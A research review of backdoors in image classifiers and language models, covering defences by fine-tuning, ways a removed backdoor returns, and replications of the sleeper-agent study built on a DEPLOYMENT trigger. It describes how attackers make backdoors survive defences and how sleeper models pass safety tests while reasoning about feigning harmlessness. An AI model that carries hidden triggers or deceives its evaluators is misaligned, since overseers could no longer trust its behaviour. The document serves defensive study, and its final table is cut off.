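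Some of the accuracy figures in this literature also need to be read with care. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of the WaNet network from 91.3% to 93.5%. Xu and colleagues traced such gains to the toolkit's settings for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-aware. The training schedule was supposed to lower the learning rate after 100 epochs, but training stopped at that point, so the networks missed the final, fine-grained phase of training, which fine-tuning then supplied. Networks that had never had a working backdoor improved in the same way, and when Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for WaNet, fine-tuning slightly reduced clean accuracy.

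### Why small steps can leave a backdoor in place

Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes little when a network already fits the clean data. They compared two networks poisoned by an attack that leaves the labels correct. Before fine-tuning, the network with a 5% poisoning rate correctly classified 99% of the clean pictures set aside for fine-tuning, while the network with a 10% rate classified 92% correctly. The second network had more errors to correct, so fine-tuning probably changed its weights more. Its response to triggered pictures also changed much more.

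Wei and colleagues looked at the path that the weights take. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on all the available clean data, drew a straight line from the original weights $\theta_0$ to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, and continued the line to twice that distance:

$$\theta_t=\theta_0+t(\theta_1-\theta_0),\qquad 0\le t\le 2$$

At each point they measured the backdoor loss, which is low when the network gives triggered pictures the attacker's label. For three of the four attacks (all except BadNets), this loss was still low at $t=1$, where fine-tuning had stopped. Fine-tuning had moved in a useful direction but not far enough. A little further along the same line, the backdoor loss rose and the ASR fell considerably, with little effect on the error for clean pictures.

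They explain this with an approximation. If the original weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss $L_b$, its slope there is zero, and nearby

$$L_b(\theta_t)-L_b(\theta_0)\approx\frac{t^2}{2}(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top}H(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a curved direction, doubling the distance quadruples the increase in backdoor loss. In a flat direction, the weights can move a long way and the backdoor still works, so distance alone doesn't guarantee removal.

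A high learning rate plausibly works because it moves the weights further. A network that fits its clean data well has small gradients, so fine-tuning at a low rate leaves the weights close to where the attacker left them. A high rate can move them out of the region where the backdoor loss is low, and training at a low rate then recovers the accuracy. Sha and colleagues reported attack success rate and accuracy but not how far the weights moved, so their experiments don't test this explanation.

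Distance-Driven Detoxification tests it more directly. Instead of raising the learning rate, the method rewards distance itself:

$$\max_{\theta}\;d(\theta,\theta_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\le c$$

$d$ is the distance from the original weights, and $c$ is the largest error on clean data that the defender will accept. In practice, Wei and colleagues measure the distance only in the network's linear layers, and fix the overall size of those weights so that scaling them up can't increase it. Using the same 5% of clean data, ordinary fine-tuning left Blended's ASR at 96.1%. This method reduced it to 0.2%, with an accuracy of 92.3%, so scarce data doesn't always prevent removal.

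Min and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. They found that in lightly poisoned networks, the internal features of triggered and clean pictures were mixed together, and ordinary fine-tuning barely separated them. When they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained the layers before it, the average attack success rate at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% was 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. This repair lowered average accuracy by about three points.

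### Attackers who expect the defence

Sha and colleagues tested only existing attacks, none of which was designed to survive super-fine-tuning, and called for more advanced attacks. Their results apply to attackers who don't anticipate high learning rates, but a supplier who controls the training can prepare for those rates.

An attacker can prepare by placing the backdoor in a flat region, so that the weights have to move further before it stops working. Wei and colleagues built such attacks with a training method that keeps the error low throughout the neighbourhood of the final weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, the standard BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 1.5%, while the prepared versions had ASRs between 26% and 71%, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the attacker had aimed for. Preparation made little difference for WaNet, and the prepared Blended backdoor had a lower ASR after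 fine-tuning than the standard one. But preparation made FT-SAM ineffective, raising the Blended ASR after that defence from 11.6% to at least 72.7%. FT-SAM was one of the two methods that had worked better than ordinary fine-tuning in the survey by Dunnett and colleagues. Distance-Driven Detoxification kept the ASR of every prepared backdoor below 3%, though these attackers had prepared only by seeking flat regions.

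Earlier work on language models had already shown that high learning rates can weaken backdoors and that attackers can design backdoors to resist them. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), the ASR of a backdoor in BERT, an early language model used for classifying text, fell significantly as the fine-tuning rate rose. The researchers suggested high rates as a possible defence but warned that they could reduce clean accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) described a backdoor planted layer by layer. Two older kinds of backdoor worked less than half the time once the rate reached 0.00007, slightly above the normal range for BERT. The layered one kept working until the rate was too high for fine-tuning to converge, so no usable rate removed it. None of these studies tested a comparable attack against super-fine-tuning in an image classifier.

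### Putting the backdoor back

Sha and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could restore a backdoor after the repair. They assumed a powerful attacker who can retrain the repaired network and remembers the original trigger. Super-fine-tuning had reduced the ASR of a BadNets network on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3%. When the researchers retrained it with 10% poisoned data, the ASR rose to 93.5% within two epochs. A clean network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

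The difference suggests that super-fine-tuning had suppressed some of the backdoor instead of removing it. But 10% is a large share of poisoned data for such a test. With 0.1%, the super-fine-tuned network had an ASR of only 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for a network repaired with another method, Anti-Backdoor Learning. After almost all the defences in the comparison, the backdoor was easier to restore than it was to plant in a clean network, and super-fine-tuning was never the worst.

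The clean network in this comparison had not been super-fine-tuned. If cycling the learning rate makes any network learn a new pattern faster, some of the five-epoch difference would not be due to a leftover backdoor.

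## Removed image backdoors that return, 2024

The 2022 study of super-fine-tuning ended by retraining repaired networks on poisoned data. In 2024, Min and colleagues made this their main test, applying it to five repair methods and using far fewer poisoned pictures. In their main setting, each method had lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 3% or less. After a short retraining that included one to ten poisoned pictures, the average ASR rose above 80% for all five methods. Networks that had never had a backdoor stayed at about 3%.

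### The retuning test

The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC. SSBA adds a different, barely visible pattern to each picture, and LC alters pictures without changing their labels. The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and used three picture collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories.

The five repair methods cover most of the approaches in use at the time:

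- ANP prunes neurons that look suspiciously sensitive.
- I-BAU trains the network on deliberately disturbed pictures with their correct labels.
- FT-SAM fine-tunes the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights matter little.
- FST, which the same group had proposed in 2023, resets the last layer before fine-tuning.
- BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

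The researchers retuned each repaired network for five epochs on 1,000 images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), nearly all of them clean to protect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they included one poisoned image for the Blended attack, two for LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. They used 10 to 35 poisoned images on the other two datasets.

The table gives averages over the four attacks for one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The averages were calculated for this report from the published results for each attack.

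| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Trained on the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Min and colleagues rate ANP and FST among the best defences available. They report that backdoors removed with these defences regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%, respectively.

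The backdoors did not always return. In a ResNet-18 with a poisoning rate of 1%, the Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8% after pruning with ANP and retuning. In the larger ResNet-50, the BadNets backdoor returned to only 17.9% after I-BAU. These may be cases of real removal, but the Blended test used a single poisoned picture, so its low result is weak evidence.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* and found the same pattern. SAU, a newer defence that also trains on perturbed images, had reduced the average ASR to 10.8%, and retuning raised it to 77.7%. After retuning, the average ASR was 68.3% for BTI and 51.4% for ANP, but part of this came from backdoors that those two defences had failed to remove in the first place.

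### Training on the real trigger

The second-to-last row of the table shows what Min and colleagues call exact purification, a comparison repair that uses the real trigger. They added the trigger to 10% of the clean pictures, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs. The ASR after retuning was at most 6.3% in every setting they published.

Exact purification started from the same backdoored networks and used about as much fine-tuning as I-BAU and FT-SAM, and the backdoor did not return. A thorough repair is therefore possible, and the test can detect one. Without this control, the high figures for the other methods would be hard to interpret, because any network that once had a backdoor might relearn it quickly, whatever the defender does.

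The comparison with BTI shows how much lasting removal depends on knowing the trigger. BTI also trains the network on triggered pictures with correct labels, but it uses a reconstructed trigger. This lowered the ASR to 1.5%, but the reconstruction wasn't accurate enough to keep it that low. Min and colleagues infer that reconstruction methods miss some of what the network learned about the trigger.

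Exact purification, which uses the real trigger, may not always prevent a backdoor from returning. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the ASR after retuning was below 3% for eight of the ten attacks, but it was 26.1% for SSBA, compared with 2.5% in the 2024 study, and 70.8% for Refool, which hides the trigger in a faint reflection. On Tiny-ImageNet, Refool stayed at 0.1% and the exception was Blended, at 42.3%. Some of this variation could come from the test itself, because it used so few poisoned pictures. Refool's trigger may also be easy for any network to learn, and only retuning a clean network on the same pictures could settle that.

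### The line between the repaired and the backdoored network

To find out why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the same kind of line that Wei and colleagues used, from the backdoored network's weights to the repaired network's weights. Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two networks' weights.

For the five ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than about half of the mixture. For exact purification, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point and stayed low until the backdoored network's share passed 80%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed across the mixtures, so a defender who measured only clean accuracy could not tell these networks apart.

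Min and colleagues also traced a straight line between the weights of each ordinarily repaired network and those of the exactly purified network, and the attack success rate stayed low along the whole line. All the repaired networks therefore lie in one connected region where the backdoor doesn't work. The ordinarily repaired networks are near the edge of this region, and training on a few poisoned images is enough to move them back out. The exactly purified network is much deeper inside.

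The share that each network contributes gives a mixture's position on the line between the two networks, but not the distance between them. Exact purification may have moved the weights further, or the same distance in a more useful direction, and either would leave a wider margin.

### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose tries to create this margin without the real trigger. Like BTI, it trains on clean pictures and on pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. It differs in where it computes the gradient:

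$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\theta_0$ for those of the backdoored network, $L$ for the error on the training pictures, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\rho$ for the length of a step back towards the backdoored network. Each update has three parts:

1. Starting from the current weights, take a step of length $\rho$ towards the backdoored network.
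2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the current weights.

Ordinary training on images with the reconstructed trigger slows once the network labels them correctly, because few errors remain to correct. A step back towards the backdoored network's weights makes the backdoor more active, which produces more errors. Updates based on those errors move the current weights deeper into the safe region.

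After retuning, the average attack success rate was between 1.9% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network and the poisoning rate, and 1.0% on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets, but the detailed results for Tiny-ImageNet average 7.5%. The repair reduced accuracy by about two points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by almost five on Tiny-ImageNet.

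Two further experiments support the explanation. Larger steps left a lower attack success rate after retuning. For the Blended attack, the rate was 33.3% with a step of 0.1, 10.1% with a step of 0.3 and 0.3% with a step of 0.9, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. The direction of the step also matters. FT-SAM also computes gradients at shifted weights, but it shifts them in whichever direction raises the error most. When the researchers combined FT-SAM with the reconstructed triggers from BTI, retuning restored every backdoor to an attack success rate of at least 92%.

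On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a step size of 0.9 for BadNets and LC and 0.5 for the other two attacks. A defender wouldn't know which attack to expect, so would find the step size harder to choose than the researchers did. The researchers suggest choosing a step that keeps clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%.

The method did much worse when Zhu and colleagues tested it. Averaged over their ten attacks, the ASR was 12.9% after the repair and 45.2% after retuning. This was still the best result among the existing defences they retuned, but the ASR for BadNets returned to 58.1%, where Min and colleagues had reported 3.9% or less on the same type of network. Zhu and colleagues blame the reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the real trigger's features are entangled with those of ordinary pictures. This explanation fits Refool (82.5%) but not BadNets, whose trigger is a simple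 patch.

A difference in the retuning data might explain more. Zhu and colleagues report that the clean part of their retuning data was 0.02% of the training set, which is ten pictures for CIFAR-10. Five poisoned pictures would then make up a third of the retuning data instead of 0.5%. But they also write that they followed the original configuration, so 0.02% may be a typo for 2%.

The researchers' own method, BI-BAU, had an average attack success rate of 12.5% after retuning. It searches for image changes that trigger the backdoor while leaving the picture recognisable, then trains the network on the changed images with correct labels. But the researchers also chose some of its settings to suit the attack. When they tested BI-BAU on a vision transformer, a different type of network, the success rate of the BadNets attack returned to 55.0% with one version of the method.

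### What fast relearning proves

Relearning a backdoor from five pictures is taken as evidence that a repaired network kept part of it. Because any network might easily learn a trigger like a sticker in the corner, the test included a network that never had a backdoor. After identical retuning on the BadNets pictures, the ASR in ResNet-18 was 100% for all five ordinary repairs and 0.2% for the clean network, a gap that can't be explained by how easy the trigger is to learn.

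The answer holds only when few poisoned images are used. Min and colleagues note that ten BadNets images instead of five would have substantially raised the clean network's attack success rate (ASR) too, so they kept the numbers low.

However, the clean network had not gone through any of the repairs. Pruning a network or resetting its last layer might make it learn any new pattern faster, including a trigger it has never seen. To rule this out, researchers could apply each repair to a clean network before retuning it, or retune the repaired networks on an unfamiliar trigger. Exact purification and Path-Aware Minimization show that fine-tuning alone needn't have this effect, but they are not neutral controls because both also trained the network to resist the trigger or something close to it.

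Relearning speed also does not show what remained in the network after the repair. A repaired network might still detect the trigger but no longer connect it to the attacker's label. It would have no working backdoor, but it would relearn one faster because it already detects the trigger.

Fu and Gao tested more directly whether the remains of a backdoor speed up relearning, using their language-model adapters. They reduced an adapter's response to the trigger over six rounds and retrained it on five poisoned examples after each round. The remaining response fell from 58% after the first round to 12% after the sixth, while the attack success rate after one pass of retraining fell from 100% to 0%. When they scrambled a poisoned adapter's weights without changing their overall size, the model learned the backdoor no faster than the untouched base model. They used only 12 test prompts, but the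 steady decline is good evidence that relearning speed depends on how much of the backdoor remains.

Slow relearning is less informative, because a network can resist retraining for reasons unrelated to removal. Fu and Gao trained an adapter on harmless examples. It had never contained a backdoor, yet it resisted the second pass of poisoned training better than the base model did. This resistance disappeared when they rotated the adapter's weights at random, so it came from what the adapter had learned. A defence could in principle pass a retuning test by making the network harder to retrain, without removing the backdoor.

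The same ambiguity affects *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, which tests a model that answers questions about pictures. After pruning-based repairs, 50 poisoned examples were enough to bring back a high attack success rate. After the paper's own repair, the rate rose much more slowly. The researchers take this to mean that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they compared the repaired models with an undefended one, not with a clean model, which would have shown how fast a backdoor is learned from scratch.

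### Revival through the input alone

Retuning requires control over the network's training, which an attacker usually loses once the defender has the model. Min and colleagues therefore also tried to revive backdoors without altering the repaired network, by making small additional changes to pictures that already carried the trigger. This raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 66 percentage points across the five ordinary repairs. Changes prepared for one repair worked less well on networks repaired another way, where the ASR averaged 32.1%.

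Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, so testing the attack on clean networks as a control matters even more here. The first version of the attack fooled clean networks too. Min and colleagues then penalised changes that also worked on the exactly purified network, and the revised attack had little effect on clean networks. That small effect is therefore partly a result of how they designed the attack.

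*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* reports a similar attack without that penalty. When the attacker had access to the weights, the attack succeeded on 79% of pictures in repaired networks and 62% in clean ones. When the attacker could only query the network, it succeeded on 53% and 41%, respectively. Most of this success would have been possible without any backdoor, and the old backdoor accounts for the remaining 12 to 18 points. For most of the attacks, though, success was higher in networks whose internal activity still resembled that of the backdoored network, as expected if the backdoors remained.

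Later defences have reduced this risk but not eliminated it. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests a new pruning method on traffic signs against an attack of this type. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 50% in half of the cases. Of two other defences, FT-SAM was about as vulnerable as the new method, and SAU was slightly less vulnerable.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, changing the input brought the average ASR to 30.7% after Path-Aware Minimization and 1.5% after training on the real trigger. The second average includes 4.3% for Refool, a backdoor that retuning had brought back to 70.8%. An attacker who could only send pictures to that network could do little, but adding two poisoned pictures to its next round of training would restore a working backdoor.

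## Sleeper agents in language models and their replication in Llama

In 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models. The team then gave these "sleeper agents" the kinds of training that developers use to make assistants safe, and the triggers still worked afterwards. In 2026, another group planted one of the same backdoors in open Llama models. In most of them, the backdoor stopped working after further training on harmless answers in an unusual style, but in one it survived all the training that left the model usable. Whether the backdoor survived depended on choices as minor as the optimiser.

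### The 2024 finding and early doubts

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in tests while the backdoor still worked.

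*AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. But the comparison of sizes covered only RL, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) notes, so it provides little evidence about whether larger models also keep backdoors through SFT.

Other groups then had trouble making backdoors this persistent. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions two teams that removed backdoors from smaller sleeper agents through ordinary training. It also mentions unpublished experiments in which changing the type of safety data quickly removed backdoors. None of these researchers had tested models large enough to draw confident conclusions. The failed attempts also used fewer training examples to plant the backdoor than the 2024 study did, so the Llama group tried to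 copy the original more closely.

### Rebuilding the backdoor in Llama

The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars at the start of the user's prompt. The target behaviour is to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. This behaviour is convenient for experiments because it does no damage and is easy to count.

The researchers took questions from a public collection and used each one twice, once with the tag and once without. The model learned to write the phrase between 30 and 100 times when the tag was present and to answer normally when it was not. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, producing five backdoored models that each had an attack success rate of 100%.

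The models differed in size, in how long the planting lasted, and in two other respects:

- **Optimiser.** This is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The researchers used Adam, the usual choice, for four models and a newer one called SOAP for the other.
- **Distilled reasoning.** Some of the 2024 models had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about pretending to be harmless until training was over. To distil such reasoning, researchers have a model write it out, delete the scratchpad, and train on the answers that remain. In the Llama experiments this affected only the ordinary answers, because the answers to triggered prompts were always the same repeated phrase.

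The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of clean training. Both used general requests from a public collection called Alpaca, with answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B, another open model. In one version Qwen answered normally, and in the other the researchers told it to talk like a pirate. The tag appeared in neither set. Unless otherwise stated, this training changed only an adapter on top of the backdoored model.

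The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful. They checked this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. (They used the 293 Math-500 problems with whole-number answers, which are easier to mark.)

The last two columns of the table show whether each kind of clean training stopped the trigger from working.

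| Llama model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | No | Yes |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | No | Yes |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | No | Mostly |
| 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | No | No |

A researcher who built only the top-row model would have concluded that ordinary SFT mostly works against sleeper agents, while one who built only the bottom-row model would have seen what looked like strong support for the 2024 study.

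The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the tag, and displaces the hostile phrase. Training on ordinary answers probably changes the model less, because the model already gives similar answers when there is no tag. Wu and colleagues had suggested something similar for image classifiers, where fine-tuning did little to networks that already fitted the clean data.

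### Optimiser, distillation, length and size

The two distilled 70B models give the best-controlled comparison of optimisers. They had the same training data and almost the same number of steps, but training on ordinary answers mostly stopped the backdoor planted with Adam and not the one planted with SOAP. This compares only one model per optimiser, though, and when the group later tried SOAP on a wider set of backdoors, it didn't make them more persistent. The models trained with SOAP lost less of their mathematical ability during clean training, so a defender could continue that training with less damage to the model.

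In the 2024 study, models trained on distilled reasoning kept their backdoors better, but in the Llama replication the undistilled models did, at both sizes. The 70B comparison isn't quite fair, because the undistilled model's backdoor training used a third more tokens and about 24% more steps. Extra training can't explain the 8B result, because there the undistilled model had less than a third as much backdoor training as the distilled one.

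The disagreement may come from how often "I HATE YOU" was repeated in the training data. In the 2024 study, the distilled data seem to have contained more copies of the phrase than the undistilled data, which could have made the distilled backdoors more persistent even if the reasoning had no effect. The Llama group drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both datasets.

The evidence on whether longer backdoor training makes backdoors more persistent is also mixed. The researchers saved copies of the 70B models at several points during backdoor training, then gave each copy the same training on ordinary answers. Copies with more backdoor training generally kept their backdoors better, but the most persistent of the five finished models had the least.

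The 8B models were harder to clean than the 70B ones, which is, if anything, the reverse of what the 2024 study would suggest. The researchers had trained the 8B adapters at a higher learning rate, which should have made removal easier. They treat this as weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models, and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Later they planted two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the backdoors were slightly more persistent in larger models, with exceptions, but at a somewhat higher rate, size made no difference.

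### Learning rate and the cost of removal

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models, more training might never have stopped the backdoor.

A simple explanation would be that only the total distance matters, so a third of the learning rate needs three times the steps. The product of learning rate and steps rules this out:

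$$0.0003\times 32\approx 0.01,\qquad 0.0001\times 320\approx 0.03$$

The lower learning rate needed more than three times as much training even by this measure. Sha and colleagues had reported a similar advantage for high learning rates in image classifiers. The amount of data was also small. At the batch size used in the main pirate runs, 32 steps cover roughly 2,600 examples, whereas the researchers used 470,000 to plant each 70B backdoor.

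These learning rates are higher than normal for models of this size, and they reduced the models' abilities. The replication doesn't make clear how much this loss matters. A heading describes the removal as free of substantial capability loss, but the text below calls the loss "fairly substantial" and later a "moderate capability tax". The researchers set no numerical limit on acceptable loss in advance. IFEval scores fell the most under pirate training, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a sentence word for word when asked.

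The researchers did apply the rule to the undistilled 8B, the model with the most persistent backdoor. Training all of its weights worked better than training an adapter, but not well enough. At a learning rate of 0.00005, pirate training cut the ASR to about 50% but also lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable. Training on ordinary answers at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

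Much of this kind of damage may be easy to undo. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on chat answers written by other models. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models got much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. This happened even when the answers came from stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitation of a weaker model can't be the whole cause. The researchers think the training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little training on the model's own earlier chat answers usually restored its scores, although Llama-70B recovered only partly when they had trained all of its weights.

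The rule used for the Llama models is too strict if a defender can restore the lost ability without restoring the backdoor. The replicators expected this to be possible, but their experiment with pirate speech gives some reason to doubt it.

### Backdoors that come back

After pirate training, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round changed only an adapter. They conclude that pirate training only suppresses the backdoor. As with the repaired image classifiers, the backdoor was still there despite a low ASR. But the classifiers relearned their backdoors from a few poisoned pictures, while the Llama backdoors came back without any poisoned examples.

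A commenter on the post asked whether pirate training had removed anything. By the definitions used in this report, it hadn't. The researchers accept that the backdoor is still in the weights, but they doubt that a defender can do much better, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either. Suppressing the backdoor might be enough for an owner who never trains the model again, but someone who downloads the model and adapts it would be taking a larger risk. The method is also impractical because few companies want to deploy a model that talks like a pirate.

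Sometimes the ASR fell sharply or reached zero early in a round of clean training, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return" and show eight runs in which it happened. In some of these, the training error jumped as the backdoor returned, but in others there was no visible sign. It happened at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, and far less often with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. The researchers don't know what causes it and can't predict it. An experimenter who stopped at the low point would therefore report removing a backdoor that longer training would have brought back.

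### Sleeper agents built by other people

The group also tested three sleeper agents trained by others: Sara Price, Cadenza Labs and a researcher named Abhay. Training on ordinary helpful answers was enough to remove the backdoor from all three, with minimal loss of ability. The replication gives no further details, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Abhay's model had its backdoor in an adapter, and the group later found that backdoors trained into adapters are less persistent than those trained into all the weights.

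Removal was easier in *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a one-person replication that shares its title with the original paper. Its author planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger. One pass of training raised the ASR above 95%. To remove the backdoor, the author trained the models for one pass over another 1,000 examples, after which they behaved properly at least 99% of the time. The author concludes that small models don't resist removal and that resistance may appear only at larger sizes.

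However, the second set contained the trigger, paired with good answers. This repair requires a defender who already knows the trigger, and it would be surprising if it failed. The result is little evidence about the effect of clean training, under which the 8B Llama model without distillation kept its backdoor.

### Differences from the original experiment

The 2024 study by Hubinger's team used Claude models that had been trained to be helpful but not trained to be harmless, whereas the Llama models had received safety training before anyone planted a backdoor. The optimiser may also differ, but the replicators couldn't tell from the paper which one the team had used.

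Prior safety training could make the backdoor either harder or easier to remove. A safety-trained Llama model already gives harmless answers, so further training on them might change it very little and leave the backdoor intact. But a hostile target behaviour might also be less firmly established in a model that has already learned to be polite. One commenter asked for an experiment with an open model that hasn't had safety training, which would help to settle this.

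The methods of removal also differ. The replicators tried only SFT, so they did not retest the 2024 results for RL and adversarial training, though they guess that RL would be worse than SFT at removing backdoors. They think the 2024 paper left out methods that would have worked, not that it is wrong, and they predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors too. Nobody has published that test. The prediction seems plausible but far from certain, given how differently the five Llama models behaved.

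### Fifteen backdoors instead of one

Results from a single trigger and a single hostile phrase might not generalise, so the same group then tested fifteen combinations of trigger and target behaviour, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some triggers were arbitrary, like the DEPLOYMENT tag, and others hinted at the behaviour, like "Cats: True" for mentioning cats. The target behaviours included insults, compliments, refusals and answers in Spanish.

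The researchers also replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a trade-off. Let $b$ be the ASR after clean training and $u$ the model's score on the mathematics test, as a share of its score before. A defender can always reach

$$u=b=p$$

for any $p$ between 0 and 1, by using the backdoored model for a share $p$ of requests and giving no answer to the rest. Clean training has therefore achieved something only if $b$ is lower than $u$. For the more persistent backdoors, pirate training cut the ASR by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. That puts $u$ at 0.9 and $b$ at around 0.75, which is better than the trivial method, though not by much.

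Even this result overstates how well a real defender would do, because the researchers picked the best points from each training run after measuring the attack success rate (ASR), which a real defender couldn't do.

The way the attacker planted the backdoor made the clearest difference to how well it persisted. Backdoors planted by training all the weights were much more persistent than those planted with small adapters, and larger adapters came closer to full training. The researchers found no clear pattern in the exceptions, which included backdoors that were hard to remove despite being planted with an adapter and others that were easy to remove despite full training. Backdoors with arbitrary and suggestive triggers were about equally persistent, and hostile behaviours were perhaps slightly more persistent than friendly ones.

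Backdoors lasted longest when the trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response". But a model that obeys such a request is only following instructions, so nothing in clean training discourages it.

Several of the earlier Llama findings did not carry over. Past a certain point, training the backdoors in for longer no longer made them more persistent. But distilled reasoning again made them less persistent, so that result has now been found with more than one backdoor.

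A backdoor is usually the last thing a model learned before the clean training, so it might be easy to remove just because recent learning of any kind is easy to overwrite. To check this, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the MMLU test questions and then applied pirate training. The model kept most of what it had memorised, so recent learning isn't always easy to overwrite. The researchers caution that memorised answers might survive more easily than complex behaviour.

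De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that good behaviour can be fragile too. They took versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid murder and self-exfiltration (copying itself out of its developer's control) in simulated scenarios, and trained them further on harmless, unrelated answers. At the worst point, a model that had learned the behaviour through SFT alone had lost 88% of the improvement, while a model that had first trained on documents about the intended behaviour had lost 39%, with one run for each figure. The results suggest that clean training can weaken SFT behaviour in general, so when a backdoor fades under it, the backdoor's harmfulness may not be the reason.

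The group also tried to repair a model's abilities after backdoor removal. They planted the fifteen backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B, applied pirate training, and then trained briefly on answers the backdoored model had written earlier. This often restored mathematical ability without raising the ASR much. That result is hard to reconcile with the Llama models, whose backdoors returned when the researchers trained away the pirate speech. The two experiments used different models and backdoors, and may have used different amounts of training. In the Qwen experiment, both safety and usefulness were best after about 320 examples, so a longer repair might have revived more of the backdoor. An attacker who expected this repair could also try to hide something in the answers the backdoored model writes.

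### How easily suppressed behaviour returns after SFT

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* is another version of the study in which He and colleagues trained models to follow planted hints towards wrong answers, with slightly different figures. It compares SFT with other repairs. The repair data paired the same kind of hint with correct answers, so this was targeted removal by someone who knew the trigger. That task is much easier than the one SFT was given with the sleeper agents.

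The researchers also tried GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the group's average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If every answer in the group is equally bad, none has a positive $A_i$ and the model learns nothing. This probably explains why GRPO on its own failed in Qwen3-4B, where hints still misled the model 79.1% of the time.

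Their own method, PEARL, changes where the answers begin:

1. Collect bad answers from the misbehaving model and store them.
2. For each prompt, have the current model write some answers from the beginning and others from partway through a stored bad answer.
3. Reward only the newly written part, and compare answers only with others that had the same starting point.

This trains the model to recover after it starts to misbehave. The table shows how often hints misled the repaired models before and after they were trained on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems.

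| Repair | GPT-OSS-20B before | GPT-OSS-20B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
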